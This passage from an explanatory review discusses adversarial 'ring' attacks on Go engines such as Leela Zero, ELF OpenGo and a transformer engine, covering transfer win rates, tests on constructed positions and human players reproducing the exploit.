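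Unlike tests by play, tests on positions can find errors that don't affect games, because the engine may never enter the positions it misjudges. For example, the adversary trained against the transformer engine beats it with rings on 13-by-13 boards, but not on 11-by-11 boards, where the engine still makes the error. Only about 2% of the adversary's training games used 11-by-11 boards, so an attacker with more practice at that size might succeed. More search can also correct the error before it affects the game. At 2,048 visits, the transformer engine lowered its estimate of White's chance of winning from the 11-by-11 position to 6.5%.

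Ju and colleagues' test of ResTNet falls between the two methods, because its games began with a ring already on the board. The networks also predicted who would own each point, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A network that predicted 0, meaning undecided, for every point would have an average squared error of 1, so the convolutional network's error of 2.58 means that it was often confidently wrong. If both networks had always been fully confident, the convolutional network would have named the wrong owner 65% of the time and ResTNet, with an error of 1.07, 27% of the time. These figures are close to the shares of games they lost from the same positions, so in this case the ownership predictions, which take less computation than playing games, gave a good indication of the results in play.

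Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is why so many engines share the flaw, but the convolutional network had learned only from human games. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may have come from ordinary mistakes in difficult positions. Even so, its large errors about ownership suggest that an engine can misjudge rings without training by self-play. That fits Wu's hypothesis about rarity, since large rings are presumably rare in human games too.

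### When a transferred attack fails

A few wins by a transferred adversary can reveal a flaw in an engine, but a low win rate is much weaker evidence that the engine is robust. All three engines in the table below had the flaw.

| Engine attacked by the original adversary | Win rate without retraining | Other evidence of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 6.1% | Human wins, misjudged test positions |
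| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | Human wins, misjudged test positions |
| Transformer engine | 2.5% | A retrained adversary won 78%, a human win, a misjudged test position |

A tester who required the adversary to win half its games would have missed the flaw every time. The attack transferred much better from the transformer to the convolutional engine, so the chance of detecting a flaw with such tests is not always near zero. It seems to depend heavily on how similarly the two engines play.

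Checking for any wins at all is a more sensitive test if the tester plays enough games. An adversary with a true win rate of 3.5% would lose 20 games in a row about half the time, but would lose 132 in a row less than 1% of the time. A long run without a win is therefore some evidence that a new engine differs from the three in the table, though the difference may still lie in the moves it chooses.

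After a failed transfer, researchers could next test the engine on constructed positions with little effort. If the engine misjudges them, the adversary probably failed to lead it into the trap. A skilled human can then try to set up the ring, or researchers can retrain the adversary on the new engine. Pelrine also beat the transformer engine by hand, at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest in that study to carry out. He built a square group like those in some of the original adversary's wins and made sure the stones surrounding the ring had plenty of liberties, so that the engine would have to notice the danger early.

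There appears to be no published adversary trained directly on Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues trained theirs against KataGo networks, including their own hardened versions, and against the transformer engine. Wu expected that an adversary trained on Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win consistently. The transformer result makes this plausible and suggests that a few hundred GPU-days might be enough if training started from the original adversary, but the compute needed has varied widely between victims.

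Without such an adversary, the best measured win rate against Leela Zero is Pelrine's six out of nine. A player with a 50% chance of winning each game would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time. The human games leave little doubt that Leela Zero has the flaw, but they do not firmly establish that any attacker can beat it more than half the time.
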